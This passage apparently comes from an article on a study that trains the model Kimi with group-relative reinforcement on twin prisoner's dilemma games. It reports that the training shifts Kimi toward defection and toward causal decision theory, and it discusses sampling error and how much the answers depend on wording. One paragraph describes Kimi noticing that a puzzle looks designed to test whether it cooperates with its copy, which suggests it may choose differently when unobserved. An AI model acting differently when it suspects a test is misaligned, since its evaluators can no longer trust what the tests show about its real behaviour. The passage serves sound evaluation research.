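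The training method favours defection anyway. For each version, the researchers sampled 16 responses and scored each by its average result against the other 15. They then reinforced responses that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. If eight of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages about −0.07, while a defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages about 1.07. Training therefore makes defection more common, even though a group of cooperators would average 1 and a group of defectors 0. Like the learners that Bell and colleagues studied, the method compares acts while holding the other players' behaviour fixed.

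In 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely after training to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The researchers stress that this shows only that such an effect is possible. They chose a simplified set-up that made the effect easy to produce, and they don't know how large it would be in the training of commercial models or whether other training would easily override it.

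The experiment also illustrates sampling error. One DTBench question mentions that users of the forum LessWrong overwhelmingly favour one-boxing. In an early test, Kimi answered "EDT" before training and "CDT" afterwards, with some rude remarks about LessWrong, which suggested that training had changed its view and perhaps made it hostile. But about 1,000 samples at each stage showed that Kimi answered "CDT" 11.8% of the time before training and 25.4% afterwards, and that it probably hadn't become more hostile in general. Two answers drawn from the untrained model would show the same switch from EDT to CDT about one time in ten.

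More samples can't remove the effects of wording. After training, Kimi's answer in 18 of 20 samples was that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it answered yes in none of 20 samples, apparently because its reasoning led it to agree that cooperation is rational. Its stated view of the same act therefore depends on whether the question mentions LessWrong, and neither answer shows what it would do if nobody asked for its view.

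A model may also recognise a question as a test. In one game from the start of training, two market stalls choose whether to hold or slash their prices. Kimi's reasoning favoured slashing at first and holding later, and it included the remark that many similar puzzles are designed to make a model cooperate with its copy. If that influences Kimi's choice, it may choose differently when the copy is a business rival's purchasing software and the prompt doesn't say that both run the same model. Epoch AI's results may also differ from everyday behaviour because it tests models at the maximum available reasoning effort, which they may not have in ordinary use.

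A behavioural test would have to put the model in situations like those it will meet in use, with real consequences and without telling it that it faces a copy or a predictor. To learn how a simulator responds to the model's rule, researchers would also have to change the rule, perhaps by further training, and see whether the simulator's forecasts change.
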